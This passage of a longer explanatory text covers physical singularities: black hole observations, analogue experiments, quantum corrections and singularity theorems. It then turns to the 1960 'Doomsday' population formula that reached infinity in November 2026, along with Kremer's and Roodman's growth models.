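### What telescopes and detectors measure

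The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, published an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 in 2019 and one of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy in 2022. Each shows a ring of light from hot gas outside the horizon, surrounding a dark patch that is larger than the horizon. A non-rotating black hole captures any passing light that comes closer to its centre than 1.5 times the horizon's radius. Because gravity bends the light that escapes, the patch appears to have a radius 2.6 times that of the horizon.

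For our galaxy's black hole, the predicted width of the patch is about 53 millionths of an arcsecond, the apparent size of a 10-centimetre object on the Moon. The measured ring is about 52 millionths wide. Images of M87 released in 2025 show that its ring stayed the same size between 2017 and 2021, while the pattern of polarised light, which traces magnetic fields in the gas, reversed direction.

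Gravitational waves also come from outside the horizon. On 14 January 2025, the LIGO detectors recorded the clearest signal up to that time, from two black holes of about 33 solar masses each that merged into one of about 63. The total horizon area rose from about 240,000 to nearly 400,000 square kilometres, which agrees with the rule that horizons don't shrink. The researchers calculated these areas from the masses and rotation, assuming the Kerr metric.

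After the merger, the new black hole vibrated like a struck bell. The team identified two tones, and in an analysis published in early 2026, the frequency of the main one was within a few percent of the prediction for a Kerr black hole. These tones depend mostly on the region where light can circle the black hole, some way outside the horizon. An object of nearly the same size but with no horizon could at first produce the same tones, followed by faint echoes, though no one has confirmed any echoes.

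None of these measurements can test a theory that changes only the inside, since nothing there can affect the waves or light outside. Einstein's equations also allow only one metric in the empty space around a spherical black hole, and it depends only on the total mass. Observers can still test a theory that changes both regions. In Sean Hayward's 2006 model, a dense core replaces the singularity and slightly changes the gravity outside. If the core's characteristic size were a tenth of r_s, the mass that determines gravity at 1.5 r_s would differ by about 0.3%. The images are accurate to roughly 10%, so they can't detect this. Even an image precise enough to rule out such a core would not rule out one that leaves the outside unchanged.

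### Black holes in a water tank

In 1981, the physicist William Unruh showed that sound in a moving fluid obeys the same equation as a simple wave near a black hole. Where the fluid flows inward faster than sound travels, sound can't escape. Ripples on shallow water behave similarly around a drain, with the vortex's rotation corresponding to the black hole's.

Torres and colleagues used such a vortex in 2017 to test the prediction that a wave circling a rotating black hole slowly enough, in the direction of its rotation, can take energy from it and leave stronger. They sent ripples toward a draining vortex in a tank 3 metres long, with water 6.25 centimetres deep, and recorded the height of the surface. They separated the ripples circling with the vortex from those circling against it, and compared their incoming and outgoing strengths. At 3.7 waves per second, ripples circling with the vortex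 came out 14% stronger, with an uncertainty of 8 percentage points.

The experiment supports the general idea that a rotating flow can amplify waves. The comparison with a black hole is only approximate, because equations like Unruh's hold for ripples much longer than the water's depth, and ripples at 3.7 waves per second are only about 11 centimetres long.

The experiment provides no evidence about the centre of a real black hole. The equation describes how waves travel through a given flow. The laws of fluids determine that flow, whereas Einstein's equations determine the shape of spacetime. The middle of the drain contains air or slow-moving water for reasons that have no counterpart in gravity. The tank also traps ripples but not light, so a camera above it can film the centre.

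### Hidden, out of reach or absent

Things can be unobservable for different reasons. Some are only out of reach of present instruments. For example, a smaller probe might measure the core of a single vortex line in liquid helium. The inside of a black hole is hidden in principle from everyone outside. To see any of it, they would have to fall in, and they could never report back. Other things, such as the infinite speed at the centre of a draining vortex, do not exist, so no instrument or journey would reveal them.

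In general relativity, the singularity of a non-rotating black hole is hidden from people outside and is not part of spacetime. If quantum effects replace the singularity with something dense but finite, the black hole contains a real object, but it is still hidden from people outside.

Measurements at the centre of a draining vortex are evidence that the water's speed there is finite, but an image of a black hole is not evidence for or against a singularity, because it would look the same either way.

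## What a singularity says about the theory that predicts it

Nobody outside a black hole can observe its centre, so physicists have to judge the singularity from the theory alone. Einstein's equations leave out terms that probably become large before the curvature becomes infinite, and this is stronger evidence that general relativity is incomplete than the infinity itself. Many physicists reason from the infinity, arguing that any theory whose equations give an infinite answer must be incomplete, and the history of the atom and the electron makes this reasoning attractive.

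### The atom and the electron

In classical physics, an electron circling a proton radiates light, because every accelerating charge does. It loses energy, moves closer to the proton, circles faster and radiates even more. If the orbit is a slowly shrinking circle, its radius r after a time t is given by

r³ = r₀³ − 4r_e²ct.

Here r₀ is the starting radius, c is the speed of light, and r_e = ke²/mc² is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ m, where e and m are the electron's charge and mass and k is the constant in the law of electric force. If the orbit starts at the size of a real hydrogen atom, 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m, the radius falls to zero in 16 trillionths of a second. At that moment the force and the total energy released are both infinite.

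In quantum mechanics, the electron has no orbit and can have only certain energies. As Crowther and De Haro explain, even at the lowest energy its average distance from the proton is greater than zero. A rough calculation shows why. An electron confined to a region of size r has a momentum of about ħ/r, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, so its total energy is about

E = ħ²/(2mr²) − ke²/r.

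Halving r doubles the electrical term but quadruples the term for the electron's motion, so below a certain size, squeezing the atom further takes energy. The total energy is lowest at r = ħ²/(mke²), which is 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m, the size of a real hydrogen atom. The electrical term is still infinite at r = 0, but the electron no longer falls there.

The energy of the electron's own electric field has a different history. Outside a sphere of radius R around the electron, this energy is

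U = ke²/(2R).

At 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ m, U already equals the energy of the electron's entire mass, mc². If the electron is a point, U is infinite. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charge, replaces this formula with one that grows much more slowly. The field's contribution to the mass, as a fraction of the total, is about

(3α/2π) ln(ħ/mcR),

where α (alpha), about 1/137, measures the strength of the electric force. At a distance of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, the classical energy is almost 10²⁰ times mc², while the quantum contribution is only 18% of the mass.

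The logarithm still becomes infinite at R = 0. Physicists work around this with renormalisation, which means using the measured mass and charge in calculations instead of trying to derive them. Physics at very short distances then has almost no effect on the predictions.

Another infinity remains, because α increases with the energy E at which particles collide. In the simplest approximation,

dα/d(ln E) = (2/3π)α².

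This is the equation for hyperbolic growth from the first chapter, with the logarithm of energy in place of time. It makes α infinite at an energy of about 10²⁸⁶ electronvolts, a point physicists call the Landau pole. Crowther and De Haro report that physicists usually ignore it, because electromagnetism merges with the weak nuclear force at a far lower energy, above which quantum electrodynamics alone is no longer the right theory. The approximation may also fail once α is large.

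Quantum theory therefore removed the atom's collapse, but it only weakened the electron's infinity and left another at an enormous energy.

### What was wrong with the classical atom

Classical theory predicted that a hydrogen atom would collapse in 16 trillionths of a second, but hydrogen atoms last for billions of years. That observation was enough to show that the theory was wrong, regardless of the infinity it also predicted. A version in which the electron stopped at the surface of the proton would have had no infinities, but it would have been just as wrong. No comparable observation contradicts what general relativity predicts at the centre of a black hole.

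Physicists still use the comparison widely. Carlo Rovelli and Francesca Vidotto, for example, liken the Big Bang singularity to the electron's fall into the nucleus and regard both as products of the classical approximation. The philosopher John Earman argues that the analogy doesn't apply.

Einstein argued in 1916 that quantum theory must modify general relativity, and his argument didn't involve singularities. In a passage quoted in *Adversus singularitates* (Romero 2012), he noted that an orbiting electron should also lose energy as gravitational waves, and he assumed that real atoms don't do this. No experiment could have checked that assumption, since hydrogen would take more than 10²⁷ years to collapse this way. But matter follows quantum rules and general relativity doesn't, and that problem would exist even if the theory had no singularities.

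### When missing terms become important

Crowther and De Haro give an argument that doesn't depend on the atom. Physicists can derive Einstein's equations from a single formula, called the action, which contains the curvature R. No known principle forbids additional terms with higher powers of the curvature:

R + aℓ²R² + bℓ⁴R³ + …

Here a and b are ordinary numbers, ℓ is a length, and R² and R³ are shorthand for every way of combining two or three factors of curvature. Physicists expect quantum gravity to produce such terms, but they could be present even if gravity were not quantum. The length ℓ might be the Planck length, √(Għ/c³), which is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, or in string theory the length of a string. Physicists normally leave the terms out because they are too small to affect any measurement.

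Each term is smaller than the one before, and the ratio between them is roughly ℓ² times the curvature. For a Schwarzschild black hole, the measure K from the fourth chapter gives a curvature of √K = √12 r_s/r³. The table shows this ratio for one solar mass, with ℓ equal to the Planck length.

| Value of r | ℓ² times the curvature |
|---|---|
| 3 km (the horizon) | 10⁻⁷⁶ |
| 1 m | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ m (about the size of a proton) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
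| 10⁻²⁰ m | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻²² m | 1 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | 6 × 10³⁸ |

For a black hole of one solar mass, all the terms are of similar size at a radius of about 10⁻²² m, and Einstein's equations are no longer a good approximation there. This cut-off is about nine trillion times the Planck length. It is larger for heavier black holes, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ m for 4.3 million solar masses. Someone who falls in from far away reaches it about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds before the singularity by their own clock, whatever the black hole's mass. These figures take ℓ to be the Planck length. If ℓ were a hundred times longer, the cut-off for one solar mass would be at 3 × 10⁻²¹ m.

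The infinity at r = 0 therefore lies outside the theory's regime of validity, but physicists can't yet calculate what happens there instead.

The first few missing terms can even give a misleading answer. Shahbazi-Moghaddam (2025), in *Constraints on the resolution of spacetime singularities*, considers a curvature of 1/t² at a time t before a singularity. Suppose that the complete theory gives 1/(t² + ℓ²) instead, which is never greater than 1/ℓ². As a series of corrections, this is

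1/t² − ℓ²/t⁴ + ℓ⁴/t⁶ − …

At t = 10ℓ, the first two terms of the series add up to the exact curvature to within about 0.01%. At t = ℓ/2, the first three terms are 4, −16 and 64 in units of 1/ℓ², while the exact curvature is 0.8. Each correction grows faster than the one before as t approaches zero, although the exact curvature has no singularity.

### Whether one number marks the limit

In particle physics, energy alone usually shows where a theory stops being reliable. Weatherall (2022), in *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?*, argues that gravity has no equivalent quantity. A black hole in the Schwarzschild metric is empty space, so the energy of matter is zero at every point, and physicists have no satisfactory definition of gravitational energy at a point. Curvature is the best substitute, but no single measure of it always works. In some gravitational waves, the curvature grows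 large while all the usual coordinate-independent measures stay at zero.

Some singular spacetimes have no curvature. A paper cone, for example, is geometrically flat because it unrolls into a flat sheet, but a straight line drawn to its tip has no smooth continuation. The argument about missing terms gives no reason to distrust general relativity for such spacetimes, and Crowther and De Haro accept that it covers only some singularities.

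Weatherall also considers places where general relativity can't predict what happens next. In the Kerr metric, the predictable region ends at the inner horizon, where the curvature is finite. If disturbances in real black holes usually make the curvature there grow without limit, then a theory that replaces general relativity at high curvature would also apply at the inner horizon. The proof by Luk and Sbierski in the previous chapter supports this, provided that disturbances outside the black hole die away at the expected rates.

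### Four attitudes

Crowther and De Haro sort physicists' and philosophers' views of singularities into four attitudes, only one of which treats them as a reason to look for a theory of quantum gravity.

Some researchers expect a singularity to disappear from existing theories once the description is more realistic. In 1995, Gary Gibbons, Gary Horowitz and Paul Townsend showed that certain black holes that look singular in four dimensions are smooth if space has small extra dimensions. Their method doesn't seem to work for the Schwarzschild black hole. In 2001, Pawel Mazur and Emil Mottola proposed that a collapsing star leaves a "gravastar", an object with no singularity or horizon that consists of a shell of fluid around a core.

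Others think that only quantum gravity can remove singularities. Martin Bojowald's 2001 model of the Big Bang uses loop quantum gravity, in which some geometrical quantities take only discrete values. In the model, time advances in steps, and the calculation continues through the moment when the universe has zero volume. The smooth equations of general relativity approximate these steps, and the singularity appears only in the approximation. The model is tentative, and physicists disagree about some of its simplifications.

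A third view is that some singularities are useful and theories should keep them. Horowitz and Robert Myers argued in 1995 that gravity without any singularities would be unstable. Einstein's equations have a version of the Schwarzschild solution with negative mass, which physicists can reject because it is singular. If a new theory made that solution smooth too, objects could have ever more negative energy, with no stable lowest state. Robert Batterman also wants to keep singularities because, as he argues about breaking drops, they help explain behaviour on larger scales.

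Finally, some people think that particular singularities don't matter. The philosopher David Wallace says this about the infinities of quantum field theory at very short distances. There are other reasons to think that the theory fails there, so the infinities provide no new information.

People can take different attitudes toward different singularities. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft told De Haro in an interview that he considers the singularities of general relativity a technical problem without much physical significance, but the Landau pole an important physical question.

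### Whether general relativity is incomplete

Earman and Erik Curiel doubt that singularities make general relativity incomplete. According to Crowther and De Haro, Earman is willing to treat them as predictions that physicists can learn from. He worries about naked singularities, whose unpredictable effects would mean that the laws "perversely undermine themselves". If cosmic censorship protects everyone from such effects, he sees no need to remove the singularity.

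Crowther and De Haro reply that if spacetime continues inside a black hole and the theory doesn't determine what happens there, the theory is incomplete, even if an event horizon hides this from anyone outside. This objection applies to the region beyond the inner horizon of a rotating black hole, but not to r = 0 in the Schwarzschild metric, where the equations predict that the paths of infalling objects end.

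Curiel points out that a singularity is not part of spacetime, so there is no place where the theory fails to give an answer. He also argues that infinite tidal forces can depend on how an object moves, so they are not simply a property of a region of spacetime. Crowther and De Haro object that in some cases, such as a Schwarzschild black hole, the forces grow without limit on every path.

Romero agrees that the world contains no singularities, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about general relativity, that it is incomplete. He considers singular solutions defective concepts and holds that no mathematical theorem can prove that a physical thing exists. In his view, Penrose's theorem and later ones prove that general relativity can't describe certain situations. He quotes Einstein and Nathan Rosen, who argued in 1935 that singularities make a theory so arbitrary that they in effect cancel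 its laws.

Romero gives a good reason not to think of a singularity as an object. But the claim that an atom's path ends is about the path, which does lie in spacetime. The theory is incomplete only if something happens to the atom after its path ends, and Romero's argument doesn't establish that. The argument about missing terms doesn't depend on settling this, because it is a reason to distrust the equations while the atom is still falling.

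### Singularity theorems with quantum effects

Penrose's 1965 theorem assumes that matter and energy never make neighbouring light rays spread apart, and quantum effects can violate this. Quanta Magazine recounts how the physicist Aron Wall replaced the assumption in 2010 with the generalised second law. If A is the area of a black hole's horizon, ℓ_P is the Planck length and S is the entropy (a measure of disorder) of everything outside, the law requires that the total

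A/(4ℓ_P²) + S

never decrease. The first term is about 10⁷⁷ for one solar mass. When a black hole emits Hawking radiation, its area shrinks, but the entropy of the radiation more than makes up for the loss.

Wall's proof holds only in the limit where quantum matter has a vanishingly small effect on spacetime. *Robust Singularity Theorem* (Bousso, 2025) extends it to small but finite effects, including those that make a black hole evaporate. The paper modifies Wall's definition of trapped surfaces, which uses the total entropy instead of the area alone.

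The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that every light ray from the trapped surface continues forever. As in Penrose's proof, at least one ray must then stay forever on the boundary of the region that signals from the surface can reach. The events that could send a signal to this ray form another region, whose edge is a horizon. By the generalised second law, the total entropy outside this horizon cannot decrease. But part of the horizon lies next to the trapped surface, where the entropy must decrease by the definition of "trapped". At least one ray must therefore end.

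As long as spacetime can be treated as classical with small quantum corrections, the theorem rules out a bounce, in which collapsing matter avoids a singularity and expands again. It assumes space is infinite and that conditions at one time determine the whole of spacetime. It also assumes the generalised second law, which has no general proof. Surjeet Rajendran, who works on bounces, told Quanta Magazine that the law could be wrong. Edgar Shaghoulian objected that Bousso's calculations allow an unlimited number of kinds of particle, while physicists know of about 17.

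Later theorems relax some of these conditions. Bousso's theorem requires that the state of a spacetime at one moment determine the rest of it. This may not hold for a black hole that evaporates completely, so the theorem might not cover that case. Engelhardt and Nagar (2026), in *A Quantum Singularity Theorem for the Evaporating Black Hole*, replace this condition with weaker ones and prove that the standard models of evaporating black holes are singular. *Entropy Obstruction to Closed Semiclassical Bounces* (2026) extends Bousso's approach to universes in which space is finite.

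Shahbazi-Moghaddam's example, 1/(t² + ℓ²), shows that a theorem that assumes small corrections can predict a singularity that the exact theory doesn't have. He therefore studied model universes in which spacetime is a thin sheet within a larger space. In these models the generalised second law holds even where the corrections are large. Two examples agree with the theorem. In one, the corrections made a black hole's singularity more severe. In the other, they removed a singularity that lay on a horizon and had no trapped surface around it.

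Like Penrose's theorem, these results concern light rays that end, and they don't prove that the curvature is infinite. They also hold only if surfaces have definite areas, which may not be true where spacetime is strongly quantum. Bousso and others suspect that light rays would still end in such a region. If so, a complete theory would describe the singularity in new terms instead of removing it.

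### Black holes without singularities

In Hayward's model from the previous chapter, r_s/r in the Schwarzschild metric becomes

r_s r²/(r³ + r_sℓ²).

This is approximately r_s/r far from the centre and r²/ℓ² close to it, so it falls smoothly to zero at the centre. It changes from one form to the other where r³ is about r_sℓ². If ℓ is the Planck length, this radius is about 10⁻²² m for one solar mass, close to where the missing terms become important. *On mass inflation and late-time divergences in limiting-curvature regular black holes* (Borissova, 2026) gives the maximum possible value of K as 24/ℓ⁴, whatever the mass.

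Hayward wrote down this metric without deriving it from a theory of gravity. Bueno, Cano and Hennigar (2024), in *Regular Black Holes From Pure Gravity*, derived a version of it for five or more dimensions by adding infinitely many powers of curvature to the action. Let y be a measure of the curvature in general relativity and ψ (psi) the same measure in the new theory, both in units of 1/ℓ². In their simplest case,

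ψ + ψ² + ψ³ + … = y.

General relativity keeps only the first term, so ψ = y. The table shows what happens with more terms.

| y (general relativity) | ψ with 2 terms | ψ with 10 terms | ψ with infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.999999 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 16 | almost 1 |

With any finite number of terms, ψ still grows without limit as y does, only more slowly. The infinite series adds up to ψ/(1 − ψ), which becomes infinite when ψ reaches 1. So ψ stays below 1 however large y becomes, and the curvature stays finite.

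Whether the corrections remove the singularity depends on their coefficients. If the coefficients shrink as quickly as 1/n!, the sum is finite for every ψ, and a mild singularity remains. Many approaches to quantum gravity predict an infinite series of corrections, but Bueno and colleagues chose their coefficients freely rather than deriving them from any of those approaches.

Their theories also don't exist in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In *Regular black holes from pure gravity in four dimensions*, Borissova and Carballo-Rubio (2026) obtained Hayward's metric in four dimensions by allowing more complicated combinations of curvature than sums of powers. The black holes in that paper are perfectly spherical and don't change with time.

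Hayward's black hole contains trapped surfaces but no singularity. It doesn't contradict Bousso's theorem, because it has an inner horizon, beyond which conditions outside no longer determine what happens. For a large black hole, this horizon is at about r = ℓ. But incoming signals gain energy there, as they do at the inner horizon of a rotating black hole. The resulting runaway growth of curvature, called mass inflation, could create a new singularity.

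Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Regular black holes in quasitopological gravity* (Frolov and Zelnikov, 2026) models the disturbance as two thin shells of light that cross inside the black hole, and finds that the curvature grows significantly only if they cross extremely close to the inner horizon. For a horizon 3 km in radius in five dimensions, its formula puts that distance at about 10⁻¹⁸⁸ m at most if ℓ is the Planck length. But *Mass inflation and thin shells in quasi-topological gravity* (Di Filippo, Kubizňák and Srinivasan, 2026) finds that the equations of these theories don't allow such shells in the non-singular black holes it examined. This invalidates both the usual argument for instability and any reassurance based on shells, and Di Filippo and colleagues consider the question open.

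Borissova treats Hayward's metric as a solution of general relativity with unusual matter and finds that a disturbance can bring back the singularity. The curvature at the inner horizon grows without limit, exponentially at first and then more slowly, because the mass parameter just inside the disturbance becomes negative. With a negative mass, Hayward's metric has infinite curvature at a certain radius, and the mass approaches the value that puts this radius at the inner horizon. This infinite curvature also gives physicists a reason to reject Hayward objects whose mass is negative everywhere, which answers Horowitz and Myers's objection.

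Nobody has tested the quantum singularity theorems or the models without singularities. Di Filippo and colleagues note that non-singular black holes can resemble ordinary ones closely enough to pass every observational test. For example, if the length scale in Hayward's non-singular model is the Planck length, the gravity of a black hole of one solar mass differs from that of a Schwarzschild black hole by about one part in 10⁷⁷ at 1.5 times the horizon's radius.

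## A population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Anyone can check a formula that reaches infinity on a calendar date by waiting for that date, whereas nobody outside a black hole can check what happens at its centre. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published such a formula for the world's population. It became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula had described almost two thousand years of population growth fairly well. It failed because people began to have fewer children, long before the world ran out of food or room.

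### How growth speeds growth

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with the usual equation for a population of N individuals, dN/dt = αN, where α is births minus deaths per individual per year. If α is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often let α fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, grows quickly at first and then levels off.

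For people, the paper assumes the opposite. People can talk to one another, so they can join forces against hunger and disease, and a larger population may do this more effectively. In that case α rises with N. If α = aN^(1/k), where a and k are positive constants, the equation becomes

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k).

To solve it, consider N^(−1/k), which shrinks as N grows. Its rate of change is

d(N^(−1/k))/dt = −(1/k) N^(−1/k − 1) dN/dt = −a/k.

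This quantity falls at a steady rate, so it reaches zero on some date T, and when it is zero, N is infinite. Before then it equals (a/k)(T − t), which gives

N = K/(T − t)^k, with K = (k/a)^k.

If k is 1, this is the hyperbolic growth from the first chapter. For any k, the growth rate at time t is k/(T − t).

The economist Michael Kremer later gave a fuller reason for the assumption in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from each invention. The rate of technical progress is then proportional to the population.

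Kremer's second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When people produce more food than they need to survive, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to the rate of technical progress, which is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic.

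Some independent evidence suggests that larger populations invent more. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the most advanced technology was in the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the technology of the four inhabited regions would rank in order of land area by chance only one time in 24. This isn't strong evidence, since the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

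### The fit of 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. The formula that fitted them best was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The estimates differed from it by about 7% on average. The error range was 5.5 years either way for the date, 14 billion for the 179 billion, and 0.009 for the exponent.

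The fraction 0.87 puts the infinity in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 was a Friday. The error range was 5.5 years, so choosing that exact day was a joke, as were some of the paper's other calculations. Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backward, the formula gives a single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The formula depends on people cooperating, which they could hardly do that far apart, so its regime of validity also has a limit in the past.

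The formula fit well partly because of the population estimates available in 1960. It gives 95 million people in the year 1, 362 million in 1500 and 833 million in 1800. The later estimates that Kremer used are 170, 425 and 900 million. The formula is too low for all three years, and by almost half for the year 1, though population growth speeds up in both sets of figures.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot didn't expect an infinite population. A line below their paper's title makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" addresses a dispute about population control between optimists, who thought that technology would always provide enough food, and pessimists, who expected famine. It supports the optimists' view about food, and concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will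 be squeezed to death".

Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold the population steady by reducing families to slightly more than two children. One suggestion was to tax larger families. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to this argument.

### The formula and the record

The table compares the formula with the actual mid-year population. The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer, and the one for 2000 comes from UN estimates. For 1975, *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977) describes the population as just passing 4 billion. The 2026 figure is a UN projection given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The actual growth rates for 1960 and 1975 are averages for the decade.

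| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2026 | about 470 | 8.3 | about 265% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the real population exceeded the formula's prediction. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in the journal Science: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). When the population reached 5 billion in 1987, it was about 6% above the prediction. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper and the predicted date. The prediction rose above the real population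 at about that time and was 14% too high by 2000.

The growth rates had diverged much earlier. The world's population grew fastest in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the rate has since fallen by more than half. From about 1973, actual growth was slower than the formula predicted. But in the 1960s the population had grown faster than predicted, because medicine and better food had cut death rates while birth rates were still high, and the formula's figure took two decades to catch up. Umpleby's title was therefore still correct in 1987, nearly twenty years after the growth rate peaked.

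The formula would still be wrong if its date were adjusted within the error range. If T were 5.5 years later and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would give a population of about 33 billion in November 2026. After T, it has no meaningful value, because it raises a negative number to the power 0.99.

### Falling birth rates

Women had an average of about 5.3 children each in 1963 (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*). UN figures reported by IISD put the average at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, so the world has come close to the family size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted, mostly without a peoplo-stat. Some governments restricted births, most severely in China, but families also became smaller in countries without such restrictions.

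Kremer argues that the acceleration ended itself. Technical progress can speed up indefinitely, but a population can grow by only a few per cent a year. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises. At first this helps more children to survive. At higher incomes, however, parents tend to have fewer children, partly because time away from work costs them more in lost wages and partly because they spend longer in education. Population growth then slows, and the population never becomes infinite as the formula predicted. Kremer stresses that rising income and falling fertility are enough to explain the slowdown, without overpopulation or environmental collapse.

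The effect missing from the 1960 formula is therefore a change in people's behaviour. It became dominant at a population of about 3.5 billion, when there was still plenty of room. Today there are about 61 people per square kilometre of land. By the formula, there would be one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

A biological limit would have come sooner than that. If every woman and girl had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow at 50% a year, and the formula's growth rate was higher than this from late 2024. Even if growth had stayed at its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year, the population would have kept up with the formula only until about 2000, because the formula's growth rate kept rising.

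### A ceiling as an alternative explanation

Not everyone identifies the same omitted effect. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that compares the formula with later data, attributes its failure to limited resources. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit of this kind, named after the 19th-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k) × [1 − (N/M)^μ].

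Here M is the largest population the world can support, and μ (mu) sets how suddenly the limit takes effect. The bracket is almost 1 when N is small, so growth is hyperbolic at first. As N approaches M, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops, which removes the singularity.

In the simplest version, k and μ are both 1, and the growth rate is highest when N is half of M. It actually peaked in 1968, when the population was about 3.5 billion, which would put the ceiling M at about 7 billion. The world passed that in the early 2010s and kept growing. Other values of the constants fit better, and several choices look reasonable, according to the page.

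A curve that fits doesn't show what caused the slowdown. If scarcity had been the cause, people would probably have become poorer and hungrier as growth slowed, and death rates would probably have risen. Instead, average incomes and life expectancy went up, and the first countries to have small families were mostly rich ones. The two explanations also imply different futures. With Verhulst's correction, the population rises toward M and stays there, but if women have fewer than two children on average, it peaks and then shrinks.

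Demographers expect the world's population to peak. The UN (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 10.6 billion in 2092. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), they think world fertility may have fallen below the replacement level in 2026, the year the formula reached infinity.

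Their study also complicates Kremer's explanation. Fertility is now falling in poor countries as well as rich ones, and among less educated people. The two economists suggest that very rich countries may eventually have the highest birth rates. Rising income therefore explains only part of the shift to smaller families, but none of this is evidence that a shortage of food or space is the cause.

### A million years of population

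Kremer tested his theory on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Over most of that time, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population, rising by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The early figures are very uncertain, but three other sets of estimates gave a similar pattern.

His result implies a date for the infinity, though he didn't calculate one. If growth had followed that rule from 1960, the population would have become infinite in about 2023. If it had followed the rule from 1990 instead, the date would be late 2025. Both dates are close to von Foerster's because the two analyses describe the same history with almost the same equation.

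The infinity comes from a simplified version of Kremer's model, in which the population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology. In the full version, the adjustment takes time and birth rates eventually fall as income rises, so the hyperbolic formula is an approximation that works while people are poor and progress is slow. Much later, the population could settle at a constant level or dwindle toward zero, depending on birth rates at very high incomes.

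### World output and the year 2047

Slower population growth need not prevent a singularity in the economy, since output could keep accelerating if each person produced more. Roodman (2020) therefore studied the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. He argues that output is a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate.

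Roodman's model adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth, to represent events such as plagues and wars. He ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. Half the runs reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output would never become infinite was one in 10⁶⁹, so infinity was practically certain. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

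Those odds hold only if the model has the right form, as Roodman acknowledges. The error range of 5.5 years in the 1960 paper had the same limitation. It measured how precisely the old data fixed the constants and did not include the chance that people would start to behave differently.

The longer series also contains less new information than it seems to. Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a fixed income per person. The figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people at $400 each. The model fits the more recent and reliable data less well. Output grew faster in the 19th century than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and more slowly since 1990.

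Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. His equations omit delay, for example. In them, innovation is continuous and its results spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to spread. He gives an example in which output depends on labour, equipment, education and technology, and people reinvest it once per generation. If everything except technology doubles, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, so there is four times as much to reinvest in the next generation. Output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764, growing extremely fast but remaining finite after any number of generations.

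Natural resources are another omitted effect. When Roodman included them in a simulation, the economy took off, used them up and collapsed. He doesn't present this as a forecast, because people might switch to other resources. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that its output could surge or crash. A later version of the analysis, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), keeps the median date of 2047. Roodman contrasts this date with the common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

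### Whether the feedback has stopped

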